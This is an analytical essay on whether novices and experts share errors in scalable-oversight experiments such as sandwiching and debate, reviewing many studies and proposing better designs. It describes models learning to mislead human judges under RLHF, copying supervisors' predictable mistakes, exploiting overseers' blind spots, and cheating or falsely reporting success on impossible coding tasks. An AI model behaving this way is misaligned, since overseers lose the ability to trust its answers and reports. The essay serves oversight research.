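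To compare novices' errors with experts', researchers need a record of which option each person chose, not just whether it was marked right. They also need either experts who answer the questions live or a corrected answer key. The first sandwiching trial had no live experts. Its novices' answers on MMLU could be compared with corrected keys, but at a fault rate of 6.49%, a set of 100 questions would contain only six or seven faulty ones, and even fewer where the key marks a wrong answer as correct.

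*GPQA* (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, has a more suitable design. Specialists and skilled non-specialists both answered difficult science questions with four options, and the non-specialists could search the web for as long as they liked. The specialists agreed with the answer key 65% of the time and the non-specialists 34%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a specialist and a non-specialist would both be wrong on about 23% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 8%. A test for shared errors would compare that 8% with how often they actually chose the same wrong option.

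A comparison of specialists' and non-specialists' errors on GPQA should use the full set of questions. Its best-known subset, Diamond, contains mainly questions that the specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. That makes Diamond a good test of whether an oversight protocol can close the gap between the two groups, but it leaves out the questions that both groups got wrong. Even with the full set, the comparison cannot detect misconceptions held by the specialists who wrote the questions, because they also supplied the answer key.

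### Which way does the evidence mislead?

Where people can check the truth, they also find and correct their mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that repeated testing corrects errors of judgement well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Such testing works poorly for judging whether an advanced AI system is safe, because the first sign of a mistake could be a disaster. If experts in mathematics and programming still approve faulty work at the rates above, experts may well do worse on questions that proofs or tests can't settle.

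In their audit, Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a mathematics answer was right. But they could not settle roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to the physics, engineering and humanities questions that had not passed unchanged. A count of confirmed errors leaves out these unsettled questions, where an expert's mistake would be hardest to notice.

Other features of the sample tend to make shared errors look more common than they are. Test-makers wrote many of these questions to be as hard as possible, so they are harder than a typical question in an oversight experiment. The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam also favored questions with wrong answer keys. Many of the recorded faults are copying slips, vague wording or overly strict tests, which novices are not especially likely to repeat.

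Shared errors probably affect at most a few per cent of questions in ordinary exam sets like MMLU, because they can't be more common than the experts' errors and many of the known faults are clerical. The upper limit is several times higher for long mathematical problems and programs. Nobody has measured a limit for judgements that can't be checked, and estimating one from expert review is risky. FrontierMath's second reviewers were specialists looking for mistakes, and they underestimated the error rate by a factor of about eight.

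## Could a superhuman model exploit shared errors without being noticed?

Even a small expert error rate could matter a great deal if a model's answers tended to fall on exactly the questions that experts get wrong. For that to happen without anyone noticing, three conditions must hold:

1. The model can predict, at least roughly, which wrong answers people will approve.
2. Something pushes its answers towards them.
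3. No later check exposes the result.

A deceptive model would deliberately exploit the errors its overseers share. Ordinary training can also lead a model to exploit them unintentionally.

### Selection without intent

Suppose that 98% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and that judges rate the incorrect 2% above the correct ones, perhaps because the errors fit a misconception the judges hold. The developers generate 16 answers and keep the judges' favourite. A correct answer wins only if all 16 are correct, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The other 28% of the time, the judges choose an error. If they pick from 100 answers, they choose an error 87% of the time.

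The model itself has not changed. It still gets 98% of its answers right, and it need not know that the judges exist.

Real models also make mistakes that judges notice, and selection removes those. Suppose 88% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain an obvious mistake and 2% contain a persuasive one.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is correct | Contains an obvious mistake | Contains a persuasive mistake |
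|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 92% | almost 0% | 8% |
| 16 | 72% | almost 0% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | almost 0% | 87% |

A little selection for the judges' approval improves the answers, because at first it removes obvious mistakes faster than it adds persuasive ones. With more selection, the answers get worse while the judges approve nearly all of them. If the experts who score the answers share the judges' misconception, measured accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as true accuracy falls from 88% to 13%.

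All this depends on the judges preferring the error to a correct answer. If they rate the two equally and break ties at random, persuasive mistakes stay at about 2% of the chosen answers, however many answers there are to choose from. A misconception that makes a wrong answer look better is therefore much more dangerous than a blind spot that only hides a flaw. But a blind spot can also lead judges to prefer an error. For example, judges who cannot see the gap in a proof may prefer a flawed proof of an impressive theorem to an honest report of partial progress.

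Training on human feedback follows the same principle, since it makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred. To affect answers to new questions, the model has to learn something the preferred answers have in common, which amounts to a rough prediction of what people will approve. The example probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes the model can find an error more attractive than the truth, and for many questions there may be no such error.

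### How well can models predict people?

Some expert mistakes are easy to predict because psychologists have documented them. A model that has read the surveys of doctors can guess that 95% will be a common answer to the positive-test question. Overseers can read the same surveys and guard against these mistakes, so undocumented mistakes are more worrying. To predict those, a model would have to generalise from what it knows about people.

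The broadest test of predicting human choices is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on records of 60,092 people who made more than ten million choices in 160 psychological experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

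Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% to the choices these people made (the geometric mean, calculated from the reported log-likelihood). Specialised psychological models assigned about 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on tasks outside its training data, such as a familiar game with a new story and a gambling game with an extra option.

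It did much worse on the task closest to judging an argument, which used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. There, the extra training raised the typical probability from 15% to 19%. If the questions had five options, as the exam's questions normally do, spreading the probability evenly would have given 20%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well but raises theoretical concerns about what this shows. Centaur's designers had suggested that it might succeed because it works somewhat like the human mind. A model could exploit human errors without this resemblance, because it would only need to predict people's verdicts. But predictions based on surface patterns may fail when people meet an unfamiliar kind of argument.

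The evidence from Centaur is also limited because the participants were not specialists judging work in their own fields. A high score for predicting people's choices can come largely from questions they answer correctly, so it does not show how well a model predicts their mistakes.

#### From prediction to steering

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) tested whether a system could use predictions of people's choices to influence them. They trained one neural network to imitate human choices in a simple game, then trained a second network to steer the first, without letting the second practise on people.

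In the game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The steering network decided when rewards would be available but had to assign 25 to each square. The 157 online workers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The network that imitated people chose it 76% of the time, so the simulation slightly overstated the effect.

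A steering network trained against a standard learning algorithm, instead of imitated people, reached only 58% against the imitated people. Steering therefore depended on a fairly accurate model of the kind of player being steered.

In another task, people pressed a key for common symbols and had to hold back for rare ones. A network reordered the symbols without changing how many there were of each, and average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. The network had no data on how any individual was responding.

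These were repetitive games, and the players were not experts in anything relevant. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that steering can push people into situations that are missing from the original data, where the imitation may no longer be accurate. The same problem would affect a model that learned about experts from their ordinary work and then showed them a kind of argument they had never seen.

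### Does a model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Training can make a model less honest if it rewards predicting what an overseer will say. Suppose developers train a model on an expert's answers to 1,000 questions, that 60 of those answers are wrong, and that the model could work out the truth on all 1,000. The model might learn to report the truth or to predict the expert's answers. As with the overseers in the earlier example, reporting the truth would score 94% and predicting the expert's answers would score 100%, because every correction of the expert would be marked as a mistake.

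Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote about this problem in 2021 and used the term "human simulator" for a model that predicts the human answer. Such a model has only learned which answers earn a reward, and it need not detect that the expert is wrong.

Whether a model learns to report honestly or to reproduce the expert's mistakes depends partly on which is easier to learn. Honest reporting already fits most of the training data. The model may never learn to reproduce the mistakes if it can't detect a pattern in them, but little prevents it from learning to do so if they are easy to predict.

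Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models as both overseer and overseen. They trained a larger language model (the student) on a smaller model's labels, some of which were wrong. They then compared the student's answers with the correct ones, which neither model had seen during this training.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the two share some mistakes. The same reasoning applies to overseers who score above the expert's own accuracy.

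Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. On some tasks, students improved early in training and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor.

Their results changed when they made the supervisor easy to imitate. They added the supervisor's opinion to every question and asked what the student thought. They then measured how far the student closed the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of a large model trained on correct answers.

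| Share of the gap closed | Original questions | Supervisor's opinion included |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 20% | 0.2% |
| With the confidence term | about 80% | 4.6% |

When the students could see the opinion, they learned to repeat it and gained almost nothing from their greater ability. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors completely random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random errors largely cancel out in training, as they do in a vote, but the student learns to repeat predictable ones.

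Later work qualifies the encouraging result about size. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), students trained without special techniques agreed with their supervisor on 87% to 90% of questions, whatever their size. Agreement fell more clearly when training included techniques that encouraged independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores the idea that students surpass their supervisors through complementary knowledge, meaning things the student already knows and its supervisor does not. If that is right, a student is unlikely to correct a mistake it shares with its supervisor.

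The supervisors in these experiments were small language models, and the students' earlier training was not designed to teach them to imitate such models. Human supervisors are easier to imitate because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and warn that their own results may therefore be too optimistic. Centaur's scores suggest that this concern is reasonable, but its weak result on logical reasoning suggests that expert judgement may be harder to imitate than simple choices.

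### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real judges to test whether models learn to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on human approval. They trained small models on two tasks: answering questions about the QuALITY stories and arguing for the answers, and writing programs.

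Human judges are too slow to use during training, so Wen and colleagues used automatic scores instead. For the stories, they tried one scorer trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the score depended on passing the two easiest tests, which is roughly how participants in a pilot study had checked programs.

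After training, 35 freelancers judged the story answers. They had access to the story and three minutes per question to choose between two options. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
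|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The students who judged programs made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on each program. Wen and colleagues reported that wrong answers about the stories had become more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Incorrect programs had become harder to read. A model rewarded for correctness instead of the stand-in for approval misled people far less often when it was wrong.

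None of these judges was a specialist with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples could also be misled, but they did not test this or compare judges of different ability.

#### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems when they tried to build on the original experiment. The training program had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The automatic scorer did not see the story at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When they repeated the experiment, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

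Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. This suggests that much of the original effect arose because the model could not learn to answer correctly in that set-up.

However, the missing text may not fully explain the original pattern. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. This does not fit well with their summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text. They did not determine whether the newer model or the written reasoning made the difference.

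They also examined only one of the three cases this way and did not repeat the tests with human judges. In the programming task, they found about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short, a less severe fault. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot read everything either, but their paper had not mentioned this.

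Chandna and colleagues agree with the other team that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on the verdicts of paid annotators.

Together, the results suggest that a model learns to give right answers when it can find them and the scorer can recognise them, and otherwise learns only to sound right. The incentive is worse when judges and experts share a misconception, because the model then loses approval for answering correctly. Neither team tested that case, since any careful reader of a QuALITY story can usually find the right answer.

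### Errors that remain after review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI consider what would happen if AI agents did most of the research on whether new AI systems are safe. They expect the research to contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, even though they assume the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

They argue that because people judge some kinds of research badly and in systematic ways, an agent that learns from those judgements will make mistakes. Reviewers notice some of these mistakes, and training makes those less common. The remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. A reviewer who finds fewer mistakes each year therefore cannot tell whether the agents are making fewer mistakes overall or only fewer visible ones.

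In the selection example, if judges rate persuasive errors equal to correct answers, selection removes the obvious mistakes, which were 10% of answers, and leaves the persuasive ones at about 2%. Nearly all the remaining errors are invisible to the judges, as Bowkis and colleagues predict, but the work as a whole has become more accurate. Invisible errors become more common only if reviewers prefer them to correct work, or if the agents move on to harder tasks.

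Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will also make "alien mistakes", which are unlike human ones. Their example is an agent that writes a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the name, it may work out what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look at file names. Information could also leak through clues too subtle for any reviewer to check, because models can sometimes identify a text's author from small details of style.

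Novices and experts can both miss an alien mistake, even if they hold no misconception, because their experience of human work has not taught them to look for it. In an oversight experiment, this would have the same effect as a shared misconception, since both groups would approve the same faulty work. Some alien mistakes will be obvious, though, and one like the file name is easy to correct once somebody has seen it.

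AI agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully. Some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow, a problem that goes beyond the obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's debates. Agents may also design the measures that other agents use to judge their work, so a hidden flaw in one measure could affect all the work that relies on it.

The evidence for the central claim is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes try to appear successful when they can't succeed. But the developers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. To show that the remaining errors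 are concentrated in reviewers' blind spots, someone would need to independently check work that reviewers had approved.

### When would a later check expose the error?

One participant answered Wentworth with the example of a superconductor, arguing that in mathematics, physics and chemistry, answers that look right tend to be right. The participant conceded that the concern was greater in biology and certainly greater for problems about society. These fields differ in how quickly and easily someone can test an answer. A faulty program may crash within a minute, while the effects of a bad public policy may take decades to appear and have many possible causes.

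Where independent checks are possible, even a few can expose a large problem. In the example with 16 answers, 28% of the chosen answers are wrong, so if someone checks ten of them at random, there is only a 4% chance that all ten are correct. A model that often benefited from shared errors would soon be found out. But if only 2% are wrong, ten checks will miss the problem about 82% of the time.

Such checks reveal little about the kinds of questions they do not cover. Developers can use measurements to train a model to be accurate in chemistry, and they may hope that the accuracy carries over to judgements about society. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether it does, because that would require evaluating judgements that people cannot check.

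Safety researchers working on very capable models cannot rely on later failures to reveal their mistakes, because the first failure could be a disaster. Adding more studies may not help much if the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on a single assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers will not know which assumptions the studies share, particularly when copies of the same model carried them out.

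### Would a capable model take the opportunity?

A model may be able to predict people's mistakes and still answer honestly. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger student models repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded them for repeating the errors. Burns and colleagues hope that a strong model will learn concepts such as truth naturally, so that modest training is enough to bring out knowledge it already has. Developers can also reward honesty directly on questions with known answers.

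So the ability to exploit a shared error is not evidence that a model does so. But ordinary scoring counts some honest answers as mistakes. In the example with 1,000 questions, an honest and better-informed model would appear to make 60 mistakes. If developers trained it until those mistakes disappeared, they would teach it to say what the expert believes.

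## Would an oversight experiment still report success?

The main oversight experiments with human judges took their correct answers from stories, exam books, medical journals and public web pages. In several of them, novices and specialists could have shared a false belief without lowering the reported accuracy.

### Hidden texts and detective stories

To test a debate, researchers need a judge who knows less than the debaters. An easy way to arrange this is to let only the debaters read a text. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), as did Akbir Khan and colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Both teams relied mainly on QuALITY, the questions about stories used in the first sandwiching trial.

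Michael's and Khan's teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would score 50%. Judges were more accurate with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors Michael's judges made in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan's team found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

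A story provides a more reliable ground truth than specialist opinion does. If two people disagree about what a character did, they can look for the passage in the story. The QuALITY answer key is still only a majority vote, but the readers who voted had all the evidence in front of them, and none had been trained in a mistaken theory of the story.

For the same reason, hidden-text debates can't test misconceptions that a whole field holds. In the positive-test problem, a debater who argues for 2% has to talk the judge through a calculation that most doctors get wrong, because no quotation can settle the dispute. The opponent can truthfully say that most doctors would answer 95%. A judge who is good at recognising the truth when a debater can point to it on a page may still reject it when it contradicts what well-informed people believe.

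Detective stories also have an objective answer, because the writer decides who did it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a mystery. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side's arguments were designed to exploit a bias through jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy reliance on whatever the judge had heard first. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

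Verdicts moved towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction. Selecting debates this way is a fair imitation of a model trained to win them, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary long-windedness.

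Nobody asked detectives or lawyers to judge the same debates. Comparing their verdicts with the writer's solution would have shown whether they were swayed too.

### Facts that people looked up

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covered a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half of its 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

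The answer key for the 121 claims came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles. Suppose the articles wrongly supported one claim. A sceptic who doubted that claim would have started with the right answer, and a debate that persuaded the sceptic to accept the claim would have counted as an improvement.

Claims that experts accepted early in the pandemic and later rejected would have been a good place to look for mistakes that novices and experts share. But Rahman and colleagues wanted a set that would stay usable, so they screened out claims whose answers depended heavily on when someone asked. That probably removed many of the claims on which expert opinion had changed.

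Recruiting two camps of judges lets a researcher notice errors that only one camp makes. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of the judges with mainstream views from 63% to 56% but raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. Comparing the camps doesn't reveal an error that both share with the journals.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested more people (507) but had a weaker answer key. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about. They took the true statements from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked the pairs. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but those who questioned a consultant did not improve.

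One pair of statements shows the risk of leaving out specialists, since an aviation historian might well have chosen the one marked false. The statement marked true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. But the ban covered only supersonic flight over land, and Concorde carried passengers to New York from 1977 to 2003. The statement marked false is that the government invested in research on such flights in the 1970s and later gave up because it thought them unviable. That is fairly close to what happened, since Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971.

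Most of the other false statements are ones no specialist would believe, such as that nobody has ever confirmed a planet outside the solar system, so nearly all the novices' mistakes were gap errors. The improvement suggests that debate can help people catch up with specialists, but the study gave them almost no chance to become more accurate than specialists.

### When people expect the model to be right

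It is easy to distrust a consultant who is wrong half the time, but real models are usually right, and people who know this may stop checking their answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied this problem by running two experiments and re-examining the transcripts of the first sandwiching trial.

In the transcripts, people who answered an MMLU question correctly sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The pattern also appeared when the original team repeated the trial with a stronger model. If people had become accurate by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the success came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what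 the model said.

An overseer can outscore both the model and their own unaided work by keeping the answers they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions, guesses among four options on the others, and can consult a model that is right 60% of the time. Alone, the person scores 55% and the model 60%. With this strategy, the person scores 76%, close to the novices' 75.4%, without examining any of the model's arguments. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 97%, only two points more than the model alone.

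The transcripts don't prove that the novices did this. People also talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern. And the strategy can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody could know the answer in advance.

#### Chatting with a model that is right three times out of four

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants answered each question, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The model's own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

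People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model.

Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found that only 72 people answered it correctly. Coin tosses would have produced about 96 correct answers. Even 72 overstates how often people caught a mistake, because in 20 of those cases the model supported the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

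Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. These participants scored 73% overall and the others scored 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also moved less towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

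#### Twenty minutes of research

People in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. Participants in the second experiment had much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain worked through 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer written by GPT-4 and estimated again. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually, but not always, right.

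Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. These did not help, as people with the suggestions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right but also, on average, when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, which the later participants received, did not prevent this.

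Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. If research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one, someone who finds no problem should raise their confidence from 75% to 79%. But when they expose an error, their confidence should drop to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 63%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

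The participants' explanations suggest why. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One, who found nothing disputing a wrong answer about surgery or law, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". A wrong answer can also contain many true statements, and verifying each one may increase the reader's trust. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so a few unusually misleading ones could account for part of the effect.

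Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Among people who had read GPT-4's answers, scores varied only a third to half as much. Ten people are too few to establish much, but we would expect this pattern if everyone in the main experiment relied on the same source.

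Novices made all of these mistakes, and the researchers caught them because specialists had verified the correct answers beforehand. Recchia and colleagues did not test specialists, and they note that the bias may be weaker in expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate. But an expert who reads a model's answer and then looks for errors in it is doing much the same job as the freelancers.

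Their results also make some other successes look less impressive. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight protocol had beaten the simplest arrangement, where the model gives the answer it favours and people decide whether to accept it. Debate has beaten consultancy, but the consultant in those tests argued for the wrong answer half the time.

### Clinicians who agreed with the model

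*FindTheFlaws*, the collection of flawed and correct solutions, contains some evidence about specialists, although Recchia and colleagues gathered it for another purpose. For the medical part, they picked 319 exam questions on which GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question. They could see GPT-4's reasoning and look things up, and they spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

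One of them, a medical resident, answered all 319 questions. On the first 149, the resident agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time, and so endorsed an answer marked wrong in the key on roughly half of those questions. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. On the remaining questions, the resident's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. This suggests that some of the earlier agreement was deference. But the doctors who took turns as the second clinician showed no such change, and it is hard to generalise from one resident.

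On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The key may have been wrong, both doctors may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, since the exam was American and most of the doctors worked in Britain. Recchia and colleagues labelled these questions unreliable and reported results only for the other 222. Excluding them makes sense for a dataset meant to have dependable answers, but it also removes the questions on which two doctors and a language model may all have been misled.

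The programming and Lojban parts depend less on opinion. The researchers ran each faulty program on test cases to confirm that it failed, and used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to confirm which Lojban sentences were grammatical. Even so, an experienced Lojban speaker objected to 18 of the questions because neither sentence obeyed a rule that the Lojban community disagrees about.

| Study | Who judged | Source of the correct answers | Could a shared error have shown up? |
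|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 novices | Exam keys and readers' votes | Not if the key contained it |
| Michael and colleagues | People who had not read the story | The story, as other readers understood it | Yes, but no profession has beliefs about the story |
| Khan and colleagues | People and language models who had not read the story | The story, as other readers understood it | Yes, but no profession has beliefs about the story |
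| Liu and colleagues | 369 people online | The writer's solution | Yes, but no specialists took part |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with opposing views | Experts' checks against journal articles | Not if the articles contained it |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people, and language models | The researchers' reading of public sources | Not if the sources contained it |
| Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias* | 192 and 106 novices | Answers verified by specialists | Not if the specialists believed it |
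| Recchia and colleagues, *FindTheFlaws* | Specialists | Test cases, a parser, exam keys and other specialists | Yes for programs and most Lojban grammar |

### Questions that specialists get wrong

To detect shared errors, researchers need to score the same verdicts twice, once against specialists' answers and once against answers that don't depend on specialists' opinions. They could start by asking specialists to answer, without a model, questions that a calculation or measurement can settle. Most specialists will get some of these wrong, as doctors do with the positive-test question. Novices would then oversee a model on a mixture of the questions that most specialists got wrong and questions that specialists get right.

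Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, and the specialists are wrong on 50 of them. The table shows invented results for two protocols.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices agree with specialists who are right (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Novices agree with specialists who are wrong (of 50) | 45 | 15 |
| Score against the specialists | 90% | 60% |
| Score against the calculation | 50% | 80% |

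The two protocols would be much harder to tell apart on an ordinary question set. If the specialists were wrong on only six questions in 100 and the novices behaved the same way, the true scores would be about 85% and 89%, and a small experiment could easily miss the difference.

Collecting questions that specialists get wrong also collects questions whose supposedly independent answer is wrong, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, so someone has to recheck the answers with particular care. The questions should be new, too, because a current model has been trained on the correct answer to the positive-test question and on decades of commentary about why doctors miss it, and could repeat both.

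Go could supply many new questions. Researchers could ask amateurs to oversee a model that recommends moves, then score their judgments twice, once against professional opinion from before 2016 and once against a modern program. The program also makes systematic mistakes, but they are unlikely to be the ones professionals made in 2010.

Such tests cover only subjects in which someone can check the answer. A protocol might pass by getting novices to do a calculation, but not help them judge how much a set of experiments proves.

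### Research finished after the model's training

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins for research questions that people judge badly. One is a task that specialists find easy to supervise and novices find hard, and the specialists' evaluation is treated as correct. This is sandwiching and has the same weakness. The other is a research problem that somebody solved after the model's training data ended.

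Suppose that in 1886 novices ask a model whether Michelson and Morley will detect the Earth's motion through the aether the following year. A physicist who believes in the aether and expects the experiment to detect this motion scores the novices' answers. Novices who agree with the physicist get a point. But if the researchers running the test wait and score the answers against the measurement, those novices are wrong and so is the physicist, because the experiment found no sign of the expected motion.

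Bowkis and colleagues suggest that non-experts work with AI agents on finished problems of this kind, so that researchers can compare different ways of organising the work. To count shared errors, researchers would also need predictions from specialists who did not know the result. Without those predictions, the experiment would show that the novices were wrong but not whether an expert would have noticed.

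Keeping the result secret would be difficult. Drafts often circulate before publication, so a model's training data may include a finding that was officially published later. Participants could also find the result with a quick search. Using older models would make more finished projects available, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, but they are less capable and probably less persuasive.

Some finished projects don't supply an independent check. If the "solution" is a paper's conclusion, and the same community decided that the paper was right, the score again depends on specialist opinion. An independent check needs a narrower question, such as what the instrument recorded or whether the treated patients lived longer.

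The experiment would also have to be large. If shared errors affected 4% of questions, a set of 50 finished projects would contain two on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Researchers could find shared errors faster by choosing results that had surprised the field, but that sample could not show how common the errors are.

Finished research is an unusual sample too, because it leaves out abandoned projects and questions that take decades to answer. Journals may prefer clear results to messy ones, and a model that does well on clear results may still mislead people on messy ones.

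### An error given to both groups

Researchers could also create a shared error. For example, they could build a computer simulation of a lake with fixed rules and train one group as specialists on it for a week. A second group, the novices, would read a single page about the simulation. Both the course and the page would contain the same false rule, perhaps that adding a predator always increases the number of plants. Two comparison groups would get correct materials.

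The novices would then oversee a model that advises them on managing the lake, and the trained specialists would score their decisions. The researchers could run the simulation to see which decisions worked. They could also reward one version of the model for good decisions and another for the specialists' approval, then check whether the second version learned to rely on the false rule.

Carro and colleagues came closest to this, using language models instead of people as judges. They instructed some of the models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft, then showed them a debate on a related point. With this instruction, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 13% of questions before the debate and 8% after it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. When most members of a panel of identical models had received the false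 belief, a majority vote preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

The models may have been playing a role. They were instructed to answer from their assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

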